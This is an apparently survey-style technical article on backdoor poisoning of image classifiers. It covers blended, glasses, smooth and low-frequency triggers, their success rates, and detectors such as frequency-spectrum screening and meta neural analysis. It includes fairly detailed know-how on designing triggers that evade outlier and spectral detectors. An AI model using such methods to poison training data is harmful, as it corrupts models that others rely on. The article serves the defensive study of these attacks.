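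In 14 of the 16 settings, clean accuracy was within 0.7 points of the unpoisoned model's 97.83%. The largest drop, to 95.59%, came from the faintest trigger and the largest number of poisoned images. A face with Hello Kitty blended in at 0.02 is almost identical to an ordinary face, so a model trained to give 1,154 such faces the wrong name is likely to make mistakes on ordinary faces too. The errors can't have been limited to the target person, who accounts for less than 0.1% of the test images. A fainter trigger is therefore harder for a person to see, but it isn't always harder to detect from the model's accuracy.

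### Blending only the glasses

For attackers who have to stand in front of somebody else's camera, Chen and colleagues also tried blending only the pixels that a pair of glasses would cover:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, m \, (k - x)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for pixels that the glasses cover and 0 for the others, which stay unchanged. This method is called Blended Accessory Injection. The training ratio was 0.2, which makes the glasses faint and hard to see. The test ratio was 1, which makes them fully opaque, as they would be if the attacker wore them.

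With medium-sized purple sunglasses and 57 poisoned images, the ASR on DeepID was above 90%, as it had been with opaque sunglasses in training. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%. Black-framed reading glasses were much less effective, with an ASR of 7.25% for a large pair with 57 poisoned images and 22.13% for a medium pair with 115. They needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses to reach a similar rate, and with 577 images every pattern tested had an ASR of over 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face and so change more pixels.

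They then tested it with real glasses. Five friends posed from five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. In each test, one friend played the attacker, and the training set received the other four friends' 20 photographs in the same glasses, plus up to 180 faces with the glasses digitally blended in.

The results varied a lot between people. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target person in all their photographs after 40 poisoned images. For each of the other three, at least one photograph still failed after 200. With the reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough for everyone to succeed in at least one photograph out of five. One success can be enough, because an attacker at a door can often turn their head and try again. These figures are rough, since with only five photographs per person, each photograph changes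 that person's success rate by 20 percentage points.

This version of the attack is also easier to detect. Chen and colleagues found that edited images were not enough and the attacker had to include real photographs. Those 20 photographs show four people in clearly visible, identical glasses, and all are labelled with a fifth person's name. Anyone who checked the target person's folder would have a good chance of noticing.

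### Three defences that fell short

In 2017 Chen and colleagues knew of no defence designed for hidden backdoors like these, so they considered three general precautions.

One defense they considered was counting the images under each label. The poisoned images are all labeled as the same person, who should therefore have suspiciously many. They rejected this idea because some people already appeared in the dataset far more often than others. That objection is fair for 57 or 115 poisoned images but weaker for 1,154. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images, so adding 1,154 would more than triple the average target's total. A high count wouldn't prove that the data was poisoned, but it would help an inspector decide which person's images to check.

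Another was to look for outliers. They computed the average of all the training images, measured how far each image was from it, and removed the 5% that were farthest away. This removed none of the poisoned images. They ran the test on the glasses attack and on an attack that uses a single photograph as its trigger, but simple geometry suggests that it would also struggle with whole-image blends. If $\mu$ is the average image, then

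$$\lVert x' - \mu \rVert \le (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert + \alpha\,\lVert k - \mu \rVert$$

A blended image's distance from the average is at most the weighted mean of the face's and the pattern's distances. At a ratio of 0.02, the pattern contributes at most 2% of its own distance, so the poisoned image stays about as far from the average as the original face. Blended images are almost ordinary by design, which makes them hard to find with a detector that searches for unusual images.

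The third precaution was to start from a model already trained on clean data. They used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. They froze the first 37 layers and trained only the last one on the poisoned dataset. The backdoor therefore had to rely on features that the frozen layers already computed. Without poisoning, this model's clean accuracy was 99.56%.

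Its effect on the attack depended on the pattern:

| Pattern | Blend ratio, training / test | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 / 0.2 | 95.70% ASR with 230 images | 92.70% ASR with 1,154 images |
| Noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | 97.43% ASR with 115 images | 99.86% ASR with 11 images |

With clean pretraining, the Hello Kitty attack needed about five times as many poisoned images. The noise attack needed fewer, and 11 were enough for an almost perfect attack. Perhaps the frozen layers, which had learned to process faces, respond to noise differently than to any real face, which would make the noise easy for the last layer to detect. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The two rows also have different test ratios, so the hundredfold gap between 11 and 1,154 images can't be attributed entirely to the choice of pattern.

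The glasses attacks were just as inconsistent. With medium sunglasses blended at 0.2 in training, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach an ASR of 95.12% on VGG-Face, compared with 57 to exceed 90% on DeepID. But with the real reading glasses, the ASR for one of the five friends reached 100% on VGG-Face after 20 poisoned images and was still below 100% on DeepID after 200. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether a pretrained model will make the attack harder or easier.

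### One name for several triggers

Later researchers made this attack a standard test called "Blended" or "Blend". They cite the same 2017 paper but don't all build the same trigger.

Some papers use a cartoon as the trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, describes Blended as a picture such as Hello Kitty spread over the whole image, with the blend ratio controlling the picture's transparency. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses this version in its ImageNet experiments, with Hello Kitty enlarged to 224×224 pixels and a blend ratio of 0.1.

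The name Blended also covers attacks that use noise or other patterns. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) blends uniform noise into CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of 0.2. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which introduces the trigger-searching detector of the same name, also draws its blended patterns from uniform noise. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) studies how to remove backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It treats noise at a ratio of 0.2 as the standard form of the attack. It then replaces the noise with one-pixel-wide coloured stripes, faint triangles or a text watermark, because some removal methods already train the model on altered images that could resemble noise.

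The trigger pattern can differ between attacks within a single paper. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), Blend uses a random pattern at 0.2 opacity, while Adaptive-Blend, a variant that shows the model only part of the trigger during training, uses a Hello Kitty image. Any difference between the two results could come from the variant's method or from the image. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) avoids this problem by using the same pattern at 20% opacity for both attacks.

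A third group of papers uses a patch instead of a trigger that covers the whole image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, use a three-by-three black-and-white patch for both BadNets and Blended. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, use a white corner patch for both attacks, opaque for BadNets and with a blend ratio of 0.2 for Blended. They trained 200 ResNet18 models with each attack on CIFAR-10, at poisoning ratios between 5% and 50%, and built a detector that recognised the poisoned models from their weights almost perfectly. The Blended result is evidence that the detector can recognise models poisoned with a faint patch, but doesn't show whether it would recognise models poisoned with a faint cartoon.

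In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) define the trigger with a mask that limits blending to a chosen region. They describe this as a combination of BadNets and Blended. Chen and colleagues used the same formula for glasses, with the frames serving as the mask. The mask could cover the whole image, but the defence assumes that the trigger is small, and this assumption doesn't suit the original Hello Kitty attack.

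Shared software explains some of this variety, but papers that use the same toolbox can still use different triggers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues took their patch from the default CIFAR settings of BackdoorBox, a popular open-source toolbox. *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* (2024), which attacks models that score photographs for quality, also builds its Blended attack with BackdoorBox, but it uses uniform noise at a ratio of 0.1 on one dataset and half that strength on another.

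On a plain mid-grey image of 32×32 pixels, with a blend ratio of 0.2, a white three-by-three patch changes nine pixels by about 25 levels each. Uniform noise across the whole image changes nearly all 1,024 pixels, with a root-mean-square change of about 15 levels. The sum of the squared changes is about 38 times as large for the noise as for the patch, even though a results table would list both as "Blended, 0.2".

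Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images and trained ResNet-18. Their semi-transparent patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 83.11% on CIFAR-10 and 87.48% on GTSRB, with clean accuracy of 90.89% and 98.65%. The opaque patch had a higher ASR on both datasets, at 96.96% and 95.38%. Lin and colleagues reported an ASR of 99.92% for Blended on CIFAR-10, but they used a 10% poisoning ratio and a slightly different network, so the gap of nearly 17 points can't be attributed to any single cause.

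The name matters even more when researchers test defences. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of their poisoned CIFAR-10 models on clean images equal to 10% of the dataset. The attack success rate of Blended fell from 83.11% to 0.81%, while that of BadNets fell only from 96.96% to 96.31%. On GTSRB, the same fine-tuning left Blended at 2.74% and BadNets at 22.11%. These results suggest that Blended is easier to remove than BadNets.

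Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their benchmark, where Blended is a whole-image trigger, most defences had a high DER against BadNets but a low one against Blended on all four datasets at the same 5% poisoning ratio. They recommend Blended as a strong baseline for testing new defences. Differences in the two studies' defences and training settings may explain part of the disagreement. But a faint nine-pixel patch and a picture spread over the entire image are also different things for a network to learn, so there is no reason to expect a defence to work equally well against both.

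## The smooth trigger and the frequency detector

Chen and colleagues searched for outliers by comparing images pixel by pixel and found none of the poisoned ones. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues compared frequencies instead. They took the DCT of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results, then did the same with triggers added to the images. They repeated this with 1,000 images from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The triggers included the white corner square of BadNets, the Hello Kitty blend, a watermark and several supposedly invisible patterns. All of them gave the images more high-frequency energy than clean photographs have, as they also did on GTSRB and on TSRD, a database of Chinese traffic signs.

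### Where the high frequencies come from

A small patch has hard edges, which take high-frequency waves to represent. At the extreme, the DCT spreads a single bright pixel's energy across the whole spectrum, because no low-frequency wave can rise and fall within one pixel. Many invisible triggers resemble fine noise, which is also high-frequency. Triggers made by a generative network, such as an artificial smile, pick up high-frequency traces when the network enlarges a small internal image to full size.

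The blended trigger is harder to explain. According to Zeng and colleagues, combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels vary more. For example, four pixels of clear sky might all have the value 200, while four pixels that cross an outline in a cartoon have the values 0, 0, 250 and 250. Blending them at a ratio of 0.2 gives 160, 160, 210 and 210, which puts a jump of 50 levels in the middle of the sky. The cartoon's edges don't line up with the photograph's, so the blend contains both sets of edges.

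But blending also weakens the photograph's own edges, by 20% in this example. If $h_x$ is the photograph's average energy at some high frequency and $h_k$ is the pattern's, and the two images are unrelated, the blend's average energy there is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 h_x + \alpha^2 h_k$$

At a ratio of 0.2 this is $0.64\,h_x + 0.04\,h_k$, which is larger than $h_x$ only if the pattern has more than nine times as much energy at that frequency as the photograph. Random noise easily does, and a cartoon with sharp black outlines may well too, but a second ordinary photograph usually doesn't. If both pictures have equal energy at that frequency, the blend has about a third less than either. So Zeng and colleagues' explanation is right for some patterns, but averaging two images doesn't generally add high-frequency energy.

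Triggers can also change how sensitive the trained model is to different frequencies. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) plotted this sensitivity as heatmaps for ResNet18. The heatmaps of networks poisoned with BadNets or Blended clearly differed from that of an unpoisoned network. *Rethinking CNN’s Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* suggests that convolutional networks learn a trigger by memorising how it changes the distribution of frequencies, which may explain the difference.

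### A detector trained on imitation triggers

Zeng and colleagues used the traces to build a detector, a small network that takes the DCT of an image and classifies the image as clean or triggered. A defender doesn't know what the attacker's trigger looks like, so they trained the detector on imitations. They took clean images and disturbed copies of them in five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place;
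- a rectangle of random colour;
- random Gaussian noise;
- a shadow of random shape;
- a faint blend with another image from the same dataset.

The training set for CIFAR-10 had 100,000 images, half clean and half disturbed. It contained none of the triggers later used in the test, but the disturbances closely resembled them. A random white rectangle looks a lot like the BadNets square, and the last disturbance is essentially the Blended attack with a new picture each time. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognise new patterns inserted by familiar methods, but it is weaker evidence about methods that the training set didn't imitate.

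The table gives the results for the Hello Kitty blend and those of a similar detector trained on ordinary pixels. Half of each test set was clean, so the false alarm rates can be calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | DCT: triggered images detected | DCT: clean images flagged | Pixels: triggered images detected | Pixels: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 2.3% | 30.90% | 1.9% |
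| GTSRB | 99.43% | 12.1% | 69.91% | 8.7% |
| PubFig | 100% | 1.4% | 91.80% | 67.3% |

The DCT detector caught 98.50% of triggered images on average across all triggers and the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, switching from pixels to frequencies tripled the detection rate for Blend and barely increased false alarms.

The detector is weakest on GTSRB, where it wrongly flags 12.1% of clean images. At test time, it would reject about one ordinary traffic sign in eight. When screening a training set with 1% poisoning, it would discard about 12 clean images for every triggered one. Losing that many clean images may be acceptable in a large dataset, but the flags would be poor evidence of an attack.

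Larger images are easier to screen. On PubFig, where the detector's input was 224 pixels wide, a simple linear classifier was enough. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier detected every watermarked image but only 28.41% of those with the BadNets square, and Zeng and colleagues needed six convolutional layers to raise the BadNets detection rate to 90.50%. They attribute the difference to larger images having more high-frequency coefficients in which a trace can appear.

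### Moving the detector to another dataset

A defender may not have enough clean images to train a detector for every dataset. Zeng and colleagues therefore applied a detector they had trained on CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, both without further training and after tuning it on 100 clean traffic-sign images and 100 disturbed ones.

| Detector tested on GTSRB | BadNets detected | Blend detected | Clean images flagged |
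|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GTSRB | 92.55% | 99.43% | 12% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 99.61% | 96.18% | 63% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, then tuned | 95.95% | 45.67% | 17% |

In the middle row, the detector caught nearly all the triggered images because it flagged most images of any kind, as the last column shows. Tuning removed most of the false alarms, but the detector then missed more than half of the images with the blended trigger. It still caught over 95% of the images with every other trigger in the test.

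Zeng and colleagues blame the difference between the two datasets, noting that the problem disappeared when they repeated the exercise on TSRD. There, the tuned CIFAR-10 detector caught 92.01% of blended images but also flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. This explanation isn't very convincing, because CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, and it is hard to see why these should be closer to Chinese traffic signs than to German ones. Another possible cause is the small tuning set. If the researchers used the five disturbances equally often, only about 20 of the 200 images were blends, which is very few for learning to recognise a faint and variable change. Repeating the tuning with different random images would help settle this.

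### From finding to reply

An attacker can respond to a detector that looks for high frequencies by using lower ones. A recent example is *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack whose default trigger alternates from one pixel to the next. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept its ASR below 1%, and deleting the highest DCT coefficients also suppressed the attack. A coarser checkerboard, which has its energy at lower frequencies, restored much of the attack's strength. Avoiding a visible trace in the spectrum has become a design goal in itself, as in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024).

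Zeng and colleagues had done the same in 2021. They found that blurring an existing trigger, the simplest way to remove its high frequencies, made for a weak attack, so they looked instead for a smooth pattern that a network also learns easily.

To do this they needed a measure of roughness, which they took from earlier work on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make an ordinary, unpoisoned model misclassify it. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, measured roughness by blurring a pattern and seeing how much the blur removed:

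$$\Omega(\delta; g) = \lVert \delta - \delta * g \rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $g$ is a low-pass filter such as a Gaussian blur, and $*$ means applying the filter. By this measure, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is rough and a gentle ramp is smooth.

The ideal trigger then solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_i L(x_i + \delta,\, y_t;\, \theta_p) + \lambda\, \Omega(\delta; g)$$

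$$\text{where} \quad \theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big( \sum_i L(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_j L(x_j + \delta,\, y_t;\, \theta) \Big)$$

$L$ is the training loss, $y_i$ is an image's true class, $y_t$ is the target class and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the poisoned model. The first line defines the goal, which is to find a smooth pattern that sends images to the target class. In the second line, the model that the attacker will face is trained on clean images plus the images $x_j$ that the attacker has poisoned. Every pixel must also stay within the valid range from 0 to 1.

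The problem is difficult because the two lines depend on each other. To judge a candidate pattern, the attacker must first train a whole network on data poisoned with it. Even a slight change to the pattern requires training again, and a search might need thousands of changes.

### Filter and rescale

Zeng and colleagues first tried to keep the roughness term as a constraint, but the gradients of a neural network kept putting sharp local spikes into the pattern. They decided to filter the pattern at every step instead, so that only its smooth part, $r = \delta * g$, survives. The triggered image is then

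$$x' = M(x + \lambda r)$$

In this version $\lambda$ no longer weighs roughness. It sets the strength of the pattern. $M$ is a min-max rescaling, which shifts and stretches the image so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1:

$$M(z) = \frac{z - \min z}{\max z - \min z}$$

The more common way to keep pixels in range is clipping, which sets values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Dabouei and colleagues had shown why this is a bad idea for smooth patterns. Suppose the pattern brightens a region that includes a white cloud. The cloud is already at 1, so only the sky beside it can get brighter. After clipping, the trigger's change to the image stops abruptly at the edge of the cloud, which creates a high-frequency feature.

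Rescaling avoids the problem by changing the whole image. If a photograph covers the full range from 0 to 1 and adding the pattern extends it to run from −0.1 to 1.1, $M$ squeezes everything by a factor of 1.2. The pattern keeps its shape, but the photograph loses about a sixth of its contrast. If a photograph's values run only from 0.3 to 0.6, $M$ stretches the contrast instead, even if the pattern is blank. Part of what the network learns could therefore be the change in contrast rather than the pattern.

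The attack also doesn't limit the total change to the image, so a smooth trigger is not necessarily faint. Wu and colleagues, who call the attack LF, note that the lack of a limit can lead to a large difference in Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how different two collections of images are.

### The heuristic search

Filtering keeps the pattern smooth but does nothing about the cost of training a new network for each candidate. Zeng and colleagues avoided that cost by never training a poisoned network during the search. They used one classifier, already trained on clean data, and looked for a smooth pattern that would make it misclassify images. In outline, the attacker:

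1. starts with a blank pattern and a random target class;
2. goes through the images that the classifier doesn't already assign to the target class, works out from the gradient which pixel changes would push each one towards it, filters those changes and adds them to the pattern;
3. tests the pattern on a subset of the images and finds the most common wrong answer, which becomes the new target class;
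4. saves the pattern if its error rate is the highest so far, and repeats from step 2 until the error rate reaches a preset level.

Because of the third step, the attacker doesn't really choose the target class. Patterns that cause errors on many different images tend to push them into a few dominant classes, and the search settles on one of these, which was class 1 on GTSRB. An attacker who wants stop signs classified as one particular other sign would have to skip this step, and might get a weaker trigger.

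The search is based on the assumption that a pattern which already misleads a clean classifier will be easy for a poisoned one to learn. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't solve the original problem and makes the results harder to interpret.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The test used a small network with six convolutional layers, both to design the trigger and as the victim model. The poisoning ratio was 10%.

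| Trigger | Dataset | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trigger | CIFAR-10 | 85.50% | 84.54% | 97.25% |
| Filtered patches and pictures, average of five | CIFAR-10 | 85.50% | 76.29% | 75.54% |
| Smooth trigger | GTSRB | 97.45% | 97.42% | 97.86% |

The optimised trigger's ASR was more than 20 points higher than that of the simply filtered triggers, and it reduced the model's clean accuracy by about one point instead of nine. The nine-point loss is surprisingly large. A blurred patch may look so much like natural shading that the network also assigns ordinary images to the target class.

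The network also learned the smooth trigger quickly. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's ASR reached around 95% within one pass through the training data, when the network still classified fewer than 30% of the training images correctly. On GTSRB, the ASR was above 90% after one pass.

These are strong results, but the network was weak even for its time, about eight percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18. But the attack doesn't seem to depend on the network being small, because Lin and colleagues reported an even higher ASR for LF on PreAct-ResNet18 at the same poisoning ratio.

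### How much would an unpoisoned model respond?

The search is for a pattern that makes an unpoisoned classifier give one particular wrong answer. To the extent that the search succeeds, the pattern works without any poisoned training images. The 97.25% may therefore reflect both a backdoor learned from poisoned data and a weakness the model would have had anyway.

A researcher can separate them with a simple control, by putting the pattern on test images, giving those images to a model trained on clean data and counting how many it assigns to the target class. Zeng and colleagues don't report this figure, nor do they report the error rate at which they stopped the search, which would have given a rough idea of it.

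The figure is probably not close to zero. Dabouei and colleagues computed smooth patterns that each work on many images and tested them on unpoisoned ImageNet classifiers. On VGG16, the network for which they designed the patterns, an unsmoothed pattern changed the predicted class of 78.3% of images, and a heavily smoothed one changed 84.5%. On four other networks, the heavily smoothed pattern changed 55.9% to 69.1%. These rates count changes to any wrong class, and ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the comparable number, the share of images that went to the single most common wrong class, must be lower.

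Later researchers ran the control for other optimised triggers. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) computes a separate perturbation for each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The table shows how often PreAct-ResNet18 classified the perturbed images as the target class, for each surrogate model the attacker used to compute the perturbations.

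| Surrogate model | ASR, unpoisoned model | ASR, model with 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by about 34 points on average, so the backdoor was real. But when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, the perturbation worked on three quarters of images without poisoning, and poisoning added only 21 points. Zeng and colleagues also used the same architecture for both. However, their trigger is a single pattern for all images, which is much harder to find than a separate perturbation for each, so its success rate on a clean model is probably lower than 75%.

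*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports a similar comparison, with a highest ASR of 45.65% before poisoning and 98.98% after. *Silent Killer* (2023) is closer to Zeng and colleagues' design because it uses one adversarial pattern for all images. It plots the trigger's success without poisoning next to the full attack's results, which should be standard practice. Optimising the patch raised the ASR by an average of 45.76 points over the same attack with an unoptimised patch. That gain doesn't separate the two effects either, because an optimised pattern could be both easier to learn and more harmful to a clean model.

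The speed of learning is the best evidence that poisoning matters for the smooth trigger. The ASR was already about 95% when the network had barely started to learn, and a pattern designed against a fully trained classifier would be unlikely to work that early. The filtered patches also support this, since they had an average ASR of 75.54% without being optimised against a classifier. Most of the 97.25% could therefore be a true backdoor, but nobody can measure how much without the control.

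The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, because the image gets the wrong label either way, but it matters a lot to a defender. If an unpoisoned model gives the target class for 40% of triggered images, removing every poisoned image from the training set would still leave an ASR of around 40%. The same problem applies to repairing a poisoned model. Some of the high ASR that remained after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their LF model may not have come from a backdoor.

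### Retraining the detector

On GTSRB, Zeng and colleagues' original detector flagged 55.31% of the images with the smooth trigger, compared with about 12% of the clean ones, so the trigger still left some trace in the spectrum. Rejecting the flagged images at test time lowered the ASR from 97.86% to 40.97%.

They then tried to improve the detector by training it further on new examples. After training on a simple filtered pattern, it detected that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other filtered patterns and on the smooth trigger. Training on the optimised smooth trigger instead helped the CIFAR-10 detector recognise a much wider range of triggers. After one pass over 20,000 images, half of which contained the trigger, it detected the smooth trigger with 82.49% accuracy and caught an average of 89.37% of images with filtered patterns that were not in its training data.

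They explain this by distances in the detector's last layer, where images with the smooth trigger were closer to the clean images than images with any of the filtered patterns were. A boundary that separates the nearest group from the clean images will usually have the more distant groups on the correct side too. This is a good reason to train detectors on the hardest examples available.

Rejecting flagged images at test time held the smooth trigger's ASR to 19.72% on CIFAR-10 and 13.27% on GTSRB. But the detector was trained on the same trigger it was tested on, and a real defender wouldn't have the attacker's pattern. A more useful test would rerun the trigger search with a different classifier and check whether the detector catches the new pattern. Zeng and colleagues show that training on a strong smooth trigger helps against weaker ones, but they don't show that it helps against another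 strong one.

The retrained detector probably also raised more false alarms on CIFAR-10. An ASR of 19.72% implies that it rejected about 80% of the triggered images. If the test set was again half clean, the overall accuracy of 82.49% then implies that it also rejected about 15% of clean images, compared with 2.3% for the original detector. On GTSRB, where false alarms were already common, the published scores imply little change.

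Zeng and colleagues also used the retrained detector to remove poisoned images before training, but this only lowered the ASR from 19.72% to 18.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.27% to 13.03% on GTSRB. The detector missed about a fifth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which would leave a poisoning ratio of around 2%, and that may have been enough for the network to learn the trigger. Alternatively, the pattern may work on models that have never been poisoned, in which case cleaning the training set could not have helped much. The missing control would show which explanation is right.

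### The meta neural analysis test

The frequency detector examines images. Zeng and colleagues also tested the smooth trigger against a method that examines trained models. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had introduced this method two years earlier. It involves training a classifier whose inputs are other classifiers.

The defender trains thousands of small models, called shadow models, half of them on clean data and half on data poisoned with random triggers. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 of each. The defender then feeds the same ten query images to every shadow model and trains a small network to tell from the outputs whether a model is poisoned. The query images start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the network to make the outputs of clean and poisoned models differ as much as possible. To check a suspicious model,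 the defender needs only its outputs for the ten queries.

Xu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The method's AUC was 0.9545 against blended triggers on CIFAR-10, with blend ratios from 0.05 to 0.2 and poisoning ratios from 5% to 50%.

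However, all of these triggers were noise. Xu and colleagues drew each pixel's value at random and independently of its neighbours, both for the shadow models and for the attacks in this test, so a smooth pattern would almost never arise. They acknowledged that future attacks might not fit their random triggers and suggested adding any new type of trigger to the shadow models.

When Zeng and colleagues applied the method to models with the smooth trigger, the AUC was 0.0776. They present this as a failure of the defence, and in practice it was. However, a method that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.5, and this one nearly always rated the poisoned models as cleaner than the clean ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.9224. The outputs clearly contained information about the backdoor, but the meta-classifier had learned to interpret it backwards. Perhaps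 models poisoned with a smooth pattern react less than clean models do to noise-like queries, whereas models poisoned with noise react more. Zeng and colleagues don't investigate this, and they don't report how many models they tested, so a small sample could also partly explain the figure.

They then included smooth triggers in the method's training, as Xu and colleagues had suggested. The AUC rose to 0.694, which is better than guessing but far below what the method achieved against noise. Detection accuracy was 42.85%, so the method misclassified more than half of the models even though it ranked them better than before. The cut-off score between "clean" and "poisoned" was evidently wrong, and a defender with a single suspicious model and no known examples of the attack could not have corrected it.

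## Triggers written into frequency coefficients

Zeng and colleagues designed their smooth trigger as a pattern of pixels. Other researchers start from an image's frequency coefficients and write the trigger there. "Low-frequency attack" can mean several different operations:

- adding a slow wave to the pixels, as in SIG, the brightness pattern from 2019;
- changing a few low-frequency coefficients, as in LFBA (short for low-frequency backdoor attack);
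- removing the high frequencies, as in the low-pass attack, where the missing detail is itself the trigger.

### Adding a wave or changing a coefficient

To make a triggered image, an LFBA attacker takes the DCT of a photograph, adds a small fixed amount to a few coefficients in the low-frequency corner, and transforms the result back into pixels:

$$x' = D^{-1}(D(x) + \delta) = x + D^{-1}(\delta)$$

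Here $D$ is the DCT, $D^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\delta$ is zero except at the chosen coefficients. The two sides are equal because the DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs. The last term doesn't depend on the photograph, so apart from rounding and clipping, the attacker adds the same faint pattern of waves to every image. *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about its own attack, FTrojan. The attacker can compute the pattern once instead of repeating the transform for each image.

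SIG and LFBA do much the same thing mathematically, but they differ in how the attacker chooses the wave and how strong it is. Barni and colleagues chose SIG's ramp and sine wave by hand, while LFBA finds its waves with a search that penalises large changes.

Researchers usually measure the size of the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

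PSNR falls as the mean squared difference between the clean and triggered pixels (MSE) rises, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, which introduced LFBA, reports a PSNR on CIFAR-10 of 25.26 dB for SIG and 44.31 dB for LFBA. These values correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 14 and 1.6 levels out of 255.

SIG's success rates in these comparisons need careful interpretation. The LFBA paper reports an ASR of 99.49% for SIG on Tiny ImageNet and uses 5% poisoning as its standard setting, but a clean-label attack can poison at most 0.5% of that dataset. Either the researchers poisoned fewer images for SIG or they changed the labels, which would make it a different attack from Barni and colleagues' original.

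### How LFBA chooses its waves

The hard part of LFBA is deciding which coefficients to change and by how much. If the changes are too small, the network won't learn them, and if they are too large, they show up in the picture or the spectrum. The attacker gives each candidate trigger a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i L(f_s(x_i'), y_t) + \lVert D(x' - x) \rVert$$

The first term is the loss of a surrogate model $f_s$ on triggered images labeled as the target class $y_t$. The second is the size of the change. One penalty covers both pixels and frequencies because, with suitable weights, the DCT preserves the total squared change.

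The surrogate stands in for the victim's model. The attacker adds each candidate trigger to the poisoned images, briefly trains the surrogate on them and measures the loss. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' search, the LFBA search favors triggers that a network learns quickly from poisoned data, which is closer to what the attacker wants.

With 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, LFBA's ASR was only around 20%. A trigger that misled clean models by itself would have had a higher ASR, so this result eases the concern that the trigger would work on an unpoisoned model.

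LFBA searches for its trigger with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The standard version also accepts some changes for the worse, often at first and rarely later, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution. It needs no gradients, which suits a choice among separate coefficients. In LFBA's published pseudocode, however, the temperature, which normally controls how often worse changes are accepted, only determines how long the search runs. Each round draws new random positions and amounts, and keeps them only if they score better than the best trigger so far. This is closer to plain random search, although that may be enough when there are only a few coefficients to choose.

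Adding the two terms also fixes the trade-off between effectiveness and a smaller change. *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Black-Box Backdoor Attack in the Spatial and Frequency Domain* (2024) instead treats the attacker's goals as separate objectives. Its search method, LADDER, looks for triggers in pixels and frequencies together, on the grounds that a trigger designed in only one leaves visible or spectral anomalies.

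### LFBA's results

The table shows LFBA's results at 5% poisoning. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, divided here into eight classes by whether the person wears make-up, is smiling and has an open mouth.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
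| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.41% | 99.39% | 99.72% | not reported | not reported |
| GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.55% | 98.42% | 99.97% | 43.71 | 0.9943 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.14% | 92.91% | 99.88% | 44.31 | 0.9971 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 54.60% | 53.64% | 99.90% | 43.54 | 0.9942 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 79.20% | 78.79% | 99.91% | 46.27 | 0.9953 |

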